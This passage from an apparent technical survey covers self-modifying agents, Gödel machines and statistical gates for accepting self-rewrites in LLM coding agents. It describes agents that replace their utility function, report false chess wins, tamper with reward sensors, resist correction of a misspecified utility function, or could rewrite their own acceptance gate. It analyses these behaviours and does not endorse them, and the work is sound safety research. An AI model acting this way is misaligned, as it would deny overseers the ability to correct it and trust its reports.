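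They also describe an infinite sequence of true systems in which each can prove that certain theorems of the next are true, so an agent can approve any number of rewrites. Each of these theorems must be a claim that something checkable holds at every time $t$, for example that the agent has not destroyed the world by time $t$. "Someone will eventually press the button" doesn't have this form, so the agent can't use this kind of trust to justify the reasoning in the procrastination paradox.

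A comparison of total rewards doesn't have this form either, because each total may be an infinite sum. Fallenstein and Soares solve this by assuming that every reward lies between 0 and 1 and that later rewards have smaller weights, with a known finite total. The new option is at least as good as the old one if the following inequality holds for every pair of times $t$ and $t'$:

$$\text{new rewards up to } t \;+\; \text{the most it could earn after } t \;\ge\; \text{old rewards up to } t'$$

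Each case is a finite calculation, provided that the expected rewards and weights are computable fractions. This condition excludes agents such as AIXI, whose expected rewards no program can compute exactly.

Weaver considers allowing the machine to act when it proves $\Box A$ as well as when it proves $A$, which solves the problem with the assistant. But the machine might prove that either $A$ or $\Box A$ is true without proving either one, and it would still not be allowed to act. It might also prove that $S$ proves $A(n)$ for every number $n$, without being able to conclude that $A(n)$ is true for every $n$.

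No consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic can always draw that last conclusion. Let $A(n)$ be the statement that the proof with number $n$ is not a proof of 0 = 1. For each $n$, either $A(n)$ is true and $S$ can check it, or $A(n)$ is false and $S$ is inconsistent, so it proves everything. $S$ can therefore show that it proves $A(n)$ for every $n$. If it could then conclude that $A(n)$ is true for every $n$, it would have proved its own consistency.

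Weaver's solution adds a new term, "assertible", for sentences that have a perfect rational justification. The enlarged system proves that all its theorems are assertible, but it has no general rule for inferring that an assertible sentence is true. Weaver proves that if the original axioms are true, the system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. A designer could therefore let the machine act on assertible sentences. But the justification for doing so still comes from outside the system, and a Gödel machine would need a similar result for statements about expected utility.

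### Expected utility without proofs

An agent might avoid the obstacle by requiring high confidence in its successor instead of certainty. Schmidhuber notes that probabilistic settings avoid some consistency problems, and *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* requires only approximate trust over a limited number of steps. But probabilities don't automatically prevent bad reasoning about successors. Fallenstein and Soares report that Paul Christiano and colleagues' system for assigning probabilities to logical statements leads to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

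Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study agents that maximise expected utility without having to prove anything. They build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They ask when such an agent would see no advantage in modifying itself, so that its way of making decisions persists, a property they call tiling.

Demski and colleagues give their agent a policy, a table with an action for every possible observation. They assume that utility depends only on the actions the agent ends up taking, and not on whether it modified itself to take them. If the agent chooses the whole table at once, it follows almost immediately that self-modification can't be strictly better, since any policy that involves it has the same utility as some policy that doesn't. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes all its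 decisions in a single calculation and never has to trust a later one.

A more realistic agent chooses each action separately and is uncertain about its other choices. Such an agent may have a good reason to modify itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is red with probability 0.8, its expected payoff is $4 for red and $2 for green, so it presses red. A modification that coordinated the two choices could earn it $10.

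Demski and colleagues therefore assume that such coordination problems don't arise. Their main theorem also allows each self-modification to change only one entry in the table, and it requires the agent to value its own future choice at least as highly as the best action it could choose. They compare this requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing what the move is. They call the limits on self-modification severe and the assumption about future choices rather strong.

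The assumption that utility depends only on actions also limits what the theorem can establish about speed-ups. Under this assumption, a faster subroutine that leads to the same action for every observation has the same utility as the slower one. A designer could count an action's timing as part of the action, but a speed-up would then change the agent's behaviour, and the agent would need some other way to estimate the value of that change. The theorem only gives conditions under which an agent has no reason to change, so it does not provide the reason a Gödel machine needs to switch.

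A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows the agent to make errors about its future choices. If it undervalues them by at most $\varepsilon$ and the other assumptions hold, no self-modification looks better than the best alternative by more than $\varepsilon$. For an agent that learns, the follow-up gives conditions under which the average error approaches zero. These require the agent either to face choices with a suitable structure or to keep exploring its environment.

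An average error close to zero still allows occasional large errors. Suppose the error is 1 in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 0 in all other rounds. The first 1,024 rounds contain 11 errors, an average of about 0.01, and the average continues to fall. But if the agent makes an irreversible rewrite in one of those 11 rounds, what it learns later may not help.

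## When a correct proof still approves a harmful change

A comparison proof shows that a change helps if the axioms are true, but it doesn't have to show by how much. An agent that doesn't know the size of the gain can't weigh it against the risk that the axioms are false.

Suppose an agent proves that a change is an improvement, and under its axioms the gain is 3 units of utility. There is a 1% chance that one axiom is false, in which case the change costs 400 units. The expected result is

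$$0.99 \times 3 - 0.01 \times 400 = -1.03,$$

so the agent should reject the change. If the gain were 5, the expected result would be +0.95 and the agent should accept. The target theorem is $Q^1 > Q^2$ in both cases, so proving it doesn't tell the agent which case it is in.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe the same problem in risk assessment. A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe assuming that the argument behind it is sound. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. They add that no argument can fully account for the possibility that it is itself flawed.

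A designer can express some of the uncertainty in the axioms, for example by replacing the axiom that the environment is of type A with one that assigns probability 0.99 to type A and 0.01 to type B. The comparison would then include the possible loss of 400, and the proof would fail. But the designer has to think of type B beforehand, and the new axiom may also be false.

Some comparison proofs do provide a usable margin. In the main speed-up example, the machine does the same work in nine tenths of the time, and each old step of work earns an unknown average reward $v$. If rewards are never negative, the worst that can happen after a switch is that the machine loses everything the old code would have earned, which is $vL$. Let $p$ be the probability of this. Ignoring the small cost of switching, the machine should switch if

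$$(1-p)\,\frac{vL}{0.9} > vL, \quad \text{that is, if } p < 0.1.$$

The unknown $v$ cancels, so the agent can accept this speed-up even with a 5% chance of total failure. If the speed-up saved only one step in a million, $p$ would have to be below one in a million.

### How much error a ranking can tolerate

Axioms can also be slightly wrong. Let $\hat Q^1$ and $\hat Q^2$ be the utilities of switching and continuing according to the axioms, and suppose that each is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value. In the worst case, the axioms overstate the value of switching by $\varepsilon$ and understate the value of continuing by $\varepsilon$. Therefore

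$$Q^1 - Q^2 \;\ge\; (\hat Q^1 - \hat Q^2) - 2\varepsilon,$$

and the ranking is safe only when the margin exceeds $2\varepsilon$. With a margin of 3 and an $\varepsilon$ of 2, the change could really be a loss of 1. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, prove a similar result for an agent that always picks the option with the highest estimated value. If its estimates are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, it loses at most $2\varepsilon$ compared with the best option.

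Neither version of Schmidhuber's target theorem requires a minimum margin. A designer could add one by changing the theorem to $Q^1 > Q^2 + 2\varepsilon$. The machine would then have to prove that the gain exceeds $2\varepsilon$ instead of only that it is positive, and it would miss smaller improvements. The designer would also need to know $\varepsilon$, which the axioms can't supply if they are the source of the error.

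The factor of 2 allows for errors in opposite directions, but many errors affect both options equally. Suppose the axioms overstate the value of switching by $c + e_1$ and the value of continuing by $c + e_2$. The error in the difference is then $e_1 - e_2$, however large $c$ is. If the axioms overstate both values by 1,000 units, the ranking doesn't change.

An error that affects only the estimate for the new code doesn't cancel out when the agent compares the new code with the old. Suppose the agent wrongly assumes that a new subroutine will never run out of memory, and so overestimates the subroutine's value by 5. A change that appears to gain 3 actually loses 2. Likewise, the false axiom in the first example is dangerous because the agent loses 400 only if it switches. If it would lose the 400 either way, switching would still gain 3.

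Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, study this cancellation in learned models that predict how well a policy will do. They show that a model ranks two policies correctly when the gap it predicts between them exceeds a bound on the error in that gap. Even if the model makes the same error about a given action in a given situation for both policies, the errors may not cancel, because the policies may visit different situations.

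They tested this with 45 policies for each of two simulated robots, a running cheetah and a walking figure. The model's rankings were close to the true ones, with rank correlations of 0.96 for the cheetah and 0.80 for the walker, where 1 means an identical order. For pairs of policies from the same training run, the error in the difference was 67% of the combined individual errors for the cheetah and 11% for the walker. So about a third of the error cancelled for the cheetah, and most of it cancelled for the walker.

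Searching for changes that look good can undo this advantage, because the search may select changes whose benefits are overestimated. When Ariq and Ahmad chose the walker policy with the best predicted score, the loss relative to the truly best candidate rose from 0.047 to 0.083 on a normalised scale as the number of candidates grew from 8 to 32. For the cheetah, the loss was tiny and shrank. They also trained ten policies per task for 500 more steps against the fixed model. This lowered the average real score by about 22 points for the cheetah and 29 for the walker, although it didn't raise the average predicted score.

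A proof searcher selects among many candidate changes. If a false axiom makes a harmful change easy to "prove" useful, the searcher may find that change before any real improvement.

An agent can limit the damage by changing its behaviour only where its model is reliable. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, assume that the agent has an inaccurate model but knows how accurate it is. Their method compares each new policy directly with the existing one, improves on it in states where the model is accurate, and keeps the existing behaviour elsewhere. In the first example, the agent could run the new code only in situations where the doubtful axiom makes no difference. Finding the best policy of this kind is computationally hard in general, so they use an approximation.

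### Small losses that add up

Suppose that every accepted change may lose up to $\varepsilon$, either because the axioms are slightly wrong or because the acceptance gate tolerates small losses, as some statistical tests do. If $Q_i$ is the true value after $i$ changes, then

$$Q_0 - Q_k = (Q_0 - Q_1) + (Q_1 - Q_2) + \dots + (Q_{k-1} - Q_k) \;\le\; k\varepsilon.$$

With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, 200 changes can lose 100 units in total, although no single comparison shows a loss of more than 0.5. The agent could also compare each new version with the original, but the two have less in common after many changes, so fewer errors cancel.

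Researchers who study medical software call this gradual decline "bio-creep". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) reports that it occurred regularly in simulations when the approval policy didn't control its error rate. Policies that controlled their error rate limited the decline and still approved most useful changes. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that earlier methods of this kind work only if the data distribution doesn't change.

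The chance of a serious mistake can also grow with each change. If each of 100 changes has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is about 63%. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin et al., 2025) limits this chance by giving successive tests error allowances that add up to a finite total. Proofs can avoid this growth because they can share the same axioms. If the only doubt about 100 proofs is a 1% chance that one shared axiom is false, the chance of any failure remains 1%. However, if that axiom is false, all 100 changes may fail together.

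### Rising scores and falling performance

The true score can fall even if the gate makes no errors about the score it measures. Moser and colleagues prove this for any even number of tasks, $2k$, in their Proposition 2. The earlier example with ten tasks is the case $k = 5$. The gate counts a task only if the program solves it within $T$ steps. After $i$ updates, the program does the following:

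- It solves the first $i$ tasks immediately.
- It fails the last $i$ tasks.
- On the tasks in between, it idles for $T+1$ steps and then gives the right answer.

For $k = 3$, there are six tasks and three updates:

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
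| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

For any $k$, the three updates raise the timed score from 0 to $k$ and lower the true score from $2k$ to $k$. The time limit makes the score computable, so the example doesn't depend on the self-referring candidates in Moser and colleagues' impossibility theorems. A gate that required proofs would accept all three updates if its utility function were the timed score, and every proof would be correct.

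Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the short time limit for each round but occasionally re-evaluating with a longer one. If $T$ is 1,000 steps, a limit of 3,000 is enough to count the slow successes, and the scores become 6, 5, 4 and 3. The agent also has to keep the older versions so it can go back to one. A longer limit still can't reveal losses on tasks that take even longer. Moser and colleagues also leave open how fast the true score can fall if the source of proposals adapts to the re-evaluation schedule.

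### Changes to the utility function

A Gödel machine can rewrite its utility function, but Schmidhuber's safeguard is that the present function judges the rewrite. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, investigate when such a safeguard works. In their example, an agent is supposed to win at chess, but it discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. What it does depends on how it values the future:

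- A "hedonistic" agent scores future events with whatever utility function it will have by then. The replacement gives it the highest possible value, so it makes the change.
- An "ignorant" agent uses its present function but assumes that it will keep acting as it does now. It sees no difference between making the change and not making it, so it may make the change by accident.
- A "realistic" agent uses its present function and predicts how the change will affect its later actions. It expects to play worse chess after the change, so it declines.

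Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its modifications and judges them by its current utility function. They prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original function. Adopting a policy that will act worse in some possible future lowers the expected utility of the present choice, so an optimal policy never does it. The guarantee covers only situations that actually arise from the agent's choices.

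The target theorem meets both conditions if the axioms are true, because its left-hand side covers the machine's whole life after the switch and uses the present $u$. But neither condition helps if $u$ is wrong. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist attempts to correct a badly specified utility function. Their result also doesn't stop the chess agent from altering the chess program so that it reports false wins. Similarly, a Gödel machine that earns 3 units whenever two input bits are both 1 might correctly prove that it should tamper with the sensor that supplies them.

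The guarantee also depends on the agent being perfectly optimal. Tětek and colleagues consider an agent whose choices may fall short of the best expected utility by up to $\varepsilon$, and whose utility gives later rewards less weight through a discount factor $\gamma$. A loss at step $t$ counts only $\gamma^{t-1}$ times as much at the start. The agent may therefore modify itself in a way that makes its expected loss, measured from step $t$ onwards, as large as

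$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, and each step earns between 0 and 1, so the agent can earn at most 10 from any step onwards. The possible loss is about 0.1 at step 23 and all 10 by step 67. Errors in knowledge are less harmful in this model. An agent that optimises perfectly loses at most 0.2 from any step onwards if its utility function is off by up to 0.01 per step, and at most about 1.65 if its beliefs about each next observation are off by up to 0.01. These limits don't grow over time, but they assume small errors, and a false axiom can be completely wrong.

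Discounting can lead even an agent that makes no errors to approve a harmful change. At the start, losing all 10 units from step 67 onwards counts as a loss of about 0.0096, so a change that causes this loss but immediately gains 0.01 satisfies the strict target theorem. If the designer introduced discounting only to simplify the calculations and cares just as much about later rewards, the change is disastrous even though the proof is correct.

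### Faulty hardware and uncertain proofs

A proof about a program depends on assumptions about the hardware and software that run it. Suppose a program does every calculation twice and starts again if the results differ. If the hardware axioms rule out faults, the second calculation is provably useless, and a speed-up proof can justify removing it. But if the real processor makes one error per billion steps, a machine with $10^{12}$ steps left will make about 1,000 errors that the program no longer detects.

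Such gaps occur in practice. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes tests that fed unusual inputs to a verified version of the compression library zlib. The tests uncovered a memory error in the Lean runtime, the software that runs the verified program.

Proof checkers can be faulty too. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the Lean developers' account of a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Someone produced the disproof with AI assistance and published it in July 2026. It exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs. Another user reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers issued a fix an hour after receiving the report. A Gödel machine with such a bug could accept an invalid proof for any rewrite.

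Schmidhuber suggests that a realistic Gödel machine should treat its hardware as probabilistic. The expected utilities would then include the chance of hardware errors, and the machine would treat its theorems as true only with some probability. In the example of the repeated calculation, the two versions would no longer always return the same outputs, so the machine would have to weigh the time saved against the extra errors.

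Checking a proof again reduces the risk from random faults. If a check takes a billion steps and each has an independent one in a billion chance of error, the check runs without error only about 37% of the time. A second check would miss the same mistake only if another fault occurred at the same step, and the chance of two faults coinciding anywhere in the proof is about one in a billion. But repeating the check doesn't catch a false axiom or a bug in the checker, because the same mistake occurs each time. A separately written checker can catch the bug, but not the false axiom.

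When theorems are only probably true, the machine again needs to know how much it could gain or lose by switching. If a target theorem holds with probability 0.999, switching is worthwhile only if the loss when the theorem is false is less than 999 times the gain when it is true.

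## Ranking versions by tests instead of proofs

By 2013, Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, had built Sleight, the part of a Gödel machine that lets a program inspect and rewrite itself while it runs. He describes it in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which collaborated on the project. A program running on Sleight can read and change its own source code, variables and record of unfinished function calls. Sleight divides execution into tiny blocks and can interrupt it between any two. On an ordinary desktop computer, this gives a program about 50 million chances per second to examine itself.

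The proofs were still missing. Steunebrink was working on a description of Sleight that a program running on it could reason about, which corresponds to the hardware axioms in Schmidhuber's design. He thought Löb's theorem might cause difficulties. He also did not know how well existing theorem provers would work, since they are usually designed on the assumption that what they reason about doesn't change during the proof. A Gödel machine's prover has to reason about running code that includes the prover itself.

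The self-modifying Lean agents described earlier use machine-checked proofs only for their answers, not for changes to their code. Most self-modifying agents rely on measurement.

### From reward records to benchmarks

Schmidhuber had judged self-modifications by measured reward before he proposed the Gödel machine. His success-story algorithm, which he published with colleagues in 1997, keeps a stack of past modifications. At each checkpoint, the agent calculates its average reward per step since the start of its life and since each modification still in force. If these averages don't rise from the oldest to the newest, the agent undoes the latest modification and checks again.

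Suppose an agent makes modification A at step 1,000, when it has earned 100 units, and modification B at step 3,000, when it has earned 400. By step 4,000 it has earned 500. Its average reward per step is 0.125 since the start, 0.133 since A and 0.1 since B, so it undoes B and keeps A.

The average since A includes everything that happened after B, so an early modification gets credit for the later ones it made possible, as it does in the target theorem. But the algorithm compares different periods of a single life, so a useless modification can look like an improvement if the environment becomes easier over time.

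The Darwin Gödel Machine tests new versions of its coding agents on benchmarks instead of proving that the changes help. It keeps an archive of agents, picks one based on the scores so far, lets it modify its own code, and adds the new version to the archive after testing it. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the language model, the score rose from 20% to 50% on a subset of SWE-bench, a collection of real software-repair tasks, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*.

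A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, also takes an agent's descendants into account when it chooses which agent to modify next. It counts the tasks that the agent and its descendants have solved, $n_s$, and failed, $n_f$. It then draws a random number for each agent from a distribution with mean

$$\frac{1+n_s}{2+n_s+n_f}$$

and modifies the agent with the highest draw. An agent with few results has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a turn even if its average is low. This system reached 56.7% on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, and the later Mendel Gödel Machine reached 78.3%. The three systems used different language models, so these scores don't show how much each search method contributed.

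### Two versions on the same tasks

Tests, like proofs, benefit from comparing two options directly. In a paired comparison, the old and new versions attempt the same tasks, and the gate studies the differences in score. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a version's score on a single task, $\rho$ the correlation between the two versions' scores, and $\Delta$ the true gain. The number of tasks needed to detect the gain is roughly

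$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)\,(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

The values $z_\alpha$ and $z_\beta$ depend on the error rates the designer will tolerate. For a 5% chance of accepting a useless change and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, $(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2$ is about 6.18.

Suppose both versions solve about half the tasks, so that $\sigma^2$ is 0.25, and the true gain is 5 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.8, the test needs about 250 tasks, or 500 runs in total. If the versions attempt separate sets of tasks, the correlation is zero and each version needs about 1,240 tasks, or 2,480 runs in total.

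Pairing helps because task difficulty cancels, like the unknown reward $R$ in the earlier example. At this correlation, the versions get different results on only about a tenth of the tasks. Out of 250, the new version alone solves about 19 and the old version alone about 6. The other 225 don't help rank them. If an agent's answers vary a lot from run to run, the correlation is lower and pairing helps less.

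### What happens when any higher score is enough

The usual gate is greedy. It accepts a candidate whenever it scores higher than the current version on a fixed set of tasks. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) describes a run in which the greedy gate accepted a new version that did better than the old one on four of 40 programming problems and worse on two. On separate test problems, the new version did worse than the old one.

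A greedy gate, which accepts any version that scores higher on the tests, often accepts changes that have no effect on average. Suppose such a change alters the result on 4 of 40 tasks, each equally likely to go either way. The new version scores higher if it does better on at least three of the four, which happens with probability 5/16, or about 31%. After 30 such proposals, the gate will have accepted about nine.

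*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured this with small language models that edited their own prompts for school mathematics problems. When no large improvement was available, the greedy gate still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. On a separate set of problems, 72% to 100% of these changes were not improvements. The weakest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 points over the run, while the strongest model's didn't change.

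### Betting on the new version

PACE is a gate that replaces the greedy rule with a betting game:

1. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1.
2. It runs both versions on the same task. If both are right or both are wrong, it moves on to the next task.
3. If only the new version is right, it multiplies the stake by 1.5. If only the old version is right, it multiplies the stake by 0.5.
4. It accepts the new version as soon as the stake reaches 20. If it runs out of tasks first, it rejects the new version.

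If the new version is no better, every bet is at best fair, so the expected stake never rises above 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. This bound holds however often the gate checks the results, so the gate can stop as soon as the stake reaches 20. Eight wins without a loss are enough, because $1.5^8$ is about 25.6. With one loss, the new version needs ten wins.

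The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so if an agent proposes 100 useless changes, PACE may accept up to five of them on average. The limit also assumes that each task is new evidence about the candidate, but the agent uses the same tasks in every round and may adapt its proposals to them. ZayxShawn treats the effect of this reuse as an empirical question.

In another experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt. Removing it raised a mid-sized model's accuracy by about 57 points. In all five runs, PACE accepted only this change, while 42% of the changes the greedy gate accepted were not improvements. PACE also used about 18% fewer evaluations because it often stopped early.

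Smaller gains are harder to detect. When the planted instruction was milder, PACE gained 14 points on average and the greedy gate gained 18. With only 40 tasks, PACE would almost always reject the 5-point gain in the earlier example, because the versions would differ on about four tasks and PACE needs at least eight wins to accept a change. With unlimited tasks, it would accept the change after around 250 tasks on average.

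### Limiting errors over a whole run

Wu and colleagues limit the chance that the agent ever accepts a change that isn't an improvement. One of their schedules gives test number $k$ the error allowance

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

If $\delta$ is 0.05, the allowance is 0.025 for the first test, 0.0083 for the second and 0.00045 for the tenth. The allowances never add up to more than 0.05, however many tests there are, so the chance of any wrong acceptance is at most 5%. This remains true even if the results of one test influence later proposals.

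For this to work, the gate must fix the candidate, the scoring method and the allowance before it sees any results. Failed tests use up their allowances too, and restarting the program must not reset $k$. Unlike a Gödel machine, the agent must not be able to rewrite the gate.

Later tests need stronger evidence. In one of Wu and colleagues' models, with at most 512 observations per test, the gate would detect a certain small gain 28.7% of the time with an allowance of 0.05, but only 4.6% of the time with the tenth test's allowance. Wu and colleagues also prove that if the allowances have a finite total and the strength of the evidence from each test has a fixed limit, the expected number of acceptances is finite even over an endless run. An agent with such a gate eventually stops changing unless it can collect ever stronger evidence.

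They tested the gates on a program that calculates integrals, where each proposal changed how finely the program divided the interval. A gate that used only eight pairs of results per proposal accepted at least one non-improvement in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The gate with shrinking allowances made no such errors and raised the average final score from 75.8% to 77.7%, but it needed about 8.9 times as many paired evaluations. A gate with a constant 5% allowance per test also made no errors and needed slightly fewer evaluations than the gate with shrinking allowances. When the program had to meet a stricter accuracy requirement, even the eight-pair gate made no errors, and it reached the same final score as the gates that used more evaluations.

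Wu and colleagues also used their gate to train an image classifier. They first proposed continuing training with a lower learning rate. Of 25,000 randomly drawn images, 3,941 were classified correctly by only the new version and 954 by only the old one. This was a gain of 11.9 percentage points, and the gate accepted the change. The next proposal had looked slightly better on the development images, but in the test it alone was right on 401 images and the version it would replace alone was right on 405, so the gate rejected it. Each test took about half a minute, compared with about four hours of training in total. The current version of the paper doesn't count some earlier acceptances as certified, because the bounds shown for them don't support the decision.

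Testing is much more expensive when every task requires a long run of a coding agent. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, describes a gate for changes to such an agent's instructions and step limits. It also spreads a fixed error budget over an unlimited number of changes. For each change, it does the following:

1. It runs both versions on the same tasks with matching random seeds.
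2. It calculates a lower bound on the average gain.
3. It subtracts a correction, because a new version may encounter different situations from those in the test. The correction is the distance between the two versions' reward distributions, multiplied by an assumed sensitivity.
4. It accepts the change if the result is no lower than a small tolerated loss.

The designer has to guess the sensitivity, and Sengupta does not prove that the gate is safe when the agent's own behaviour generates the data. A round with this gate took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 minutes for the rest of the scheduled system, so Sengupta turned the gate off for the main experiments.

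In a separate run with only this gate active, the gate accepted no changes. The agent solved 36 of 52 software-repair tasks in that run, while a control run with the same configuration solved 29. The full system, without the gate, solved 34. Sengupta attributes its gain of five tasks over the control to the system's algorithms, but the two runs with the same configuration differed by seven.

### Accepting some bad changes to keep more good ones

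Gao and colleagues argue that gates of this kind reject too many useful changes. Their gate, TRUST, accepts a new version if there is strong enough evidence that it isn't worse by a chosen amount or more. They set this amount at 10 points. TRUST also limits the expected share of accepted changes that are this harmful, and the limit was 30% in their experiments. A change that loses 9 points doesn't count as an error, and such losses can add up.

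The gate works as follows:

1. It divides the total allowance of 0.30 over 30 rounds, which gives each round 0.01 by default. A language model may raise or lower a round's share before the test, depending on how promising the candidate looks.
2. It multiplies the round's share by one plus the number of changes accepted so far. The result is the error allowance $\alpha$ for this test.
3. It draws up to 40 tasks from a pool of 200, runs both versions on each, and updates a stake much as PACE does. Ties raise the stake slightly, because a tie is evidence against a 10-point loss.
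4. It demands slightly better results when it draws from tasks used in earlier rounds, since the agent may have adapted its proposals to them.
5. It accepts the new version if the stake reaches $1/\alpha$.

With the default shares, the first acceptance requires a stake of 100, and after two acceptances the requirement falls to about 33. The gate can lower the requirement because it limits the proportion of accepted changes that are bad, and one bad change among ten is a smaller proportion than one among two. The guarantee also assumes that the correction for reused tasks is large enough, and Gao and colleagues have no method for determining its size from data.

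They compared TRUST with other gates on two question-answering benchmarks and a programming benchmark, using two language models and five runs for each combination. These are the averages over the six combinations:

| Gate | Accepted changes that were not improvements | Final gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.59% | 23.6 |
| PACE | 1.1% | 22.4 |
| TRUST | 2.78% | 24.8 |
| Wu and colleagues, Hoeffding version | 0% | 2.8 |
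| Wu and colleagues, Bernstein version | 0% (accepted nothing) | 0 |

The last two rows are versions of Wu and colleagues' gate that use different formulas for the lower bound on the gain. The Hoeffding version accepted only three changes across all runs.

TRUST had the highest average gain, but the greedy gate was only about one point behind and finished ahead in two of the six combinations. Nearly half of the changes the greedy gate accepted were not improvements, but it accepted about half of the real improvements, while TRUST accepted about one in seven. TRUST had a clearer advantage in stability, as its largest drop in score during a run averaged 0.05 points, compared with 5.0 for the greedy gate.

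Gao and colleagues designed TRUST and ran the comparison themselves. They gave the starting agent known weaknesses, so large improvements were available early. They also used 300 test tasks to determine whether each change helped, and 300 is too few to classify very small effects reliably.

The poor results of Wu and colleagues' gate depend heavily on the small number of tasks per round. Suppose the tasks are pass-or-fail and the new version never loses to the old one. From the settings in the comparison, one can calculate how many of 40 tasks it has to win:

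| Gate | Wins needed | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 2.5 |
| TRUST, first round, default share | 5 | 12.5 |
| PACE | 8 | 20 |
| Wu and colleagues, Hoeffding version, first round | 13 | 32.5 |
| Wu and colleagues, Hoeffding version, last round | 21 | 52.5 |

The Hoeffding version is this strict even though Gao and colleagues allowed it a 50% chance of making at least one error over the run. The strictness comes mainly from the formula, which has to cover any scores within the permitted range, rather than from limiting errors over the whole run. In their image experiment, Wu and colleagues used an exact test for pass-or-fail results. With the same error allowances, that test would require only three wins in the first round and eight in the last.

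### Choosing which changes to test

An agent can also run fewer evaluations by testing only its most promising proposals. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* describes a system that does this for code edits. It first tests 96 trial edits and uses the results to fit a simple formula that predicts an edit's score from the score of the version being edited and eight numbers that summarise the text of the edit. In each later round, the system generates eight edits and tests only the one with the highest predicted score.

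The predictions' rank correlation with measured scores was only between 0.18 and 0.34, but a weak ranking can still be better than picking an edit at random. A wrong prediction may waste a test or leave a good edit untested, but it can't by itself make the system adopt a bad edit, because the system chooses its final version by measured score.

The experiment compared this system with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's selection method at the same total number of evaluations. With GPT-4o on a set of Python programming tasks, this system's final version solved 87.0% of the held-out tasks, compared with 85.1% for the other method. The 95% interval for the difference is −0.9 to 4.7 points, so the advantage may be due to chance. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the scores were 86.6% and 86.5%. The trial edits used 6,144 of the 8,496 evaluations in each run, so this approach would save more in a longer search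 that could keep using the same formula.

### What a test leaves out

A test runs the real program on real hardware, so it doesn't depend on axioms about either. It also estimates how much better one version performs than another. But its result applies only to the kind of tasks it used. For example, Wu and colleagues' guarantee for the image classifier covers average accuracy on one fixed pool of images. It doesn't establish that the new version is better on other images, or that the same training method would work as well from a different random start.

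A new version can also score higher on average but fail disastrously in rare cases. If it completes 250 test tasks without a serious failure, its true rate of serious failure could be as high as about 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent that performs a million tasks would fail seriously about 12,000 times. A proof can rule out such failures for every input if its axioms are true.

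The largest difference is that the target theorem takes later self-modifications into account, while these gates compare only two fixed versions. Suppose a change makes a coding agent 3 points better at repairing software but much worse at improving its own code. A gate that measures only software repair will accept the change, even if the agent would have gained 20 points from improvements it can no longer find. The Huxley-Gödel Machine partly allows for this by counting the results of an agent's descendants, but it can do so only after those descendants exist, and it uses the results only to decide which agent to modify next.

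To test for such effects directly, a designer would have to let both versions keep modifying themselves and compare the resulting systems. Suppose this took 50 pairs of futures, with 20 rounds of self-modification in each future and 80 task runs per round. The comparison would require 160,000 task runs, compared with 500 for the paired test of two fixed versions, and would still cover only the next 20 rounds.
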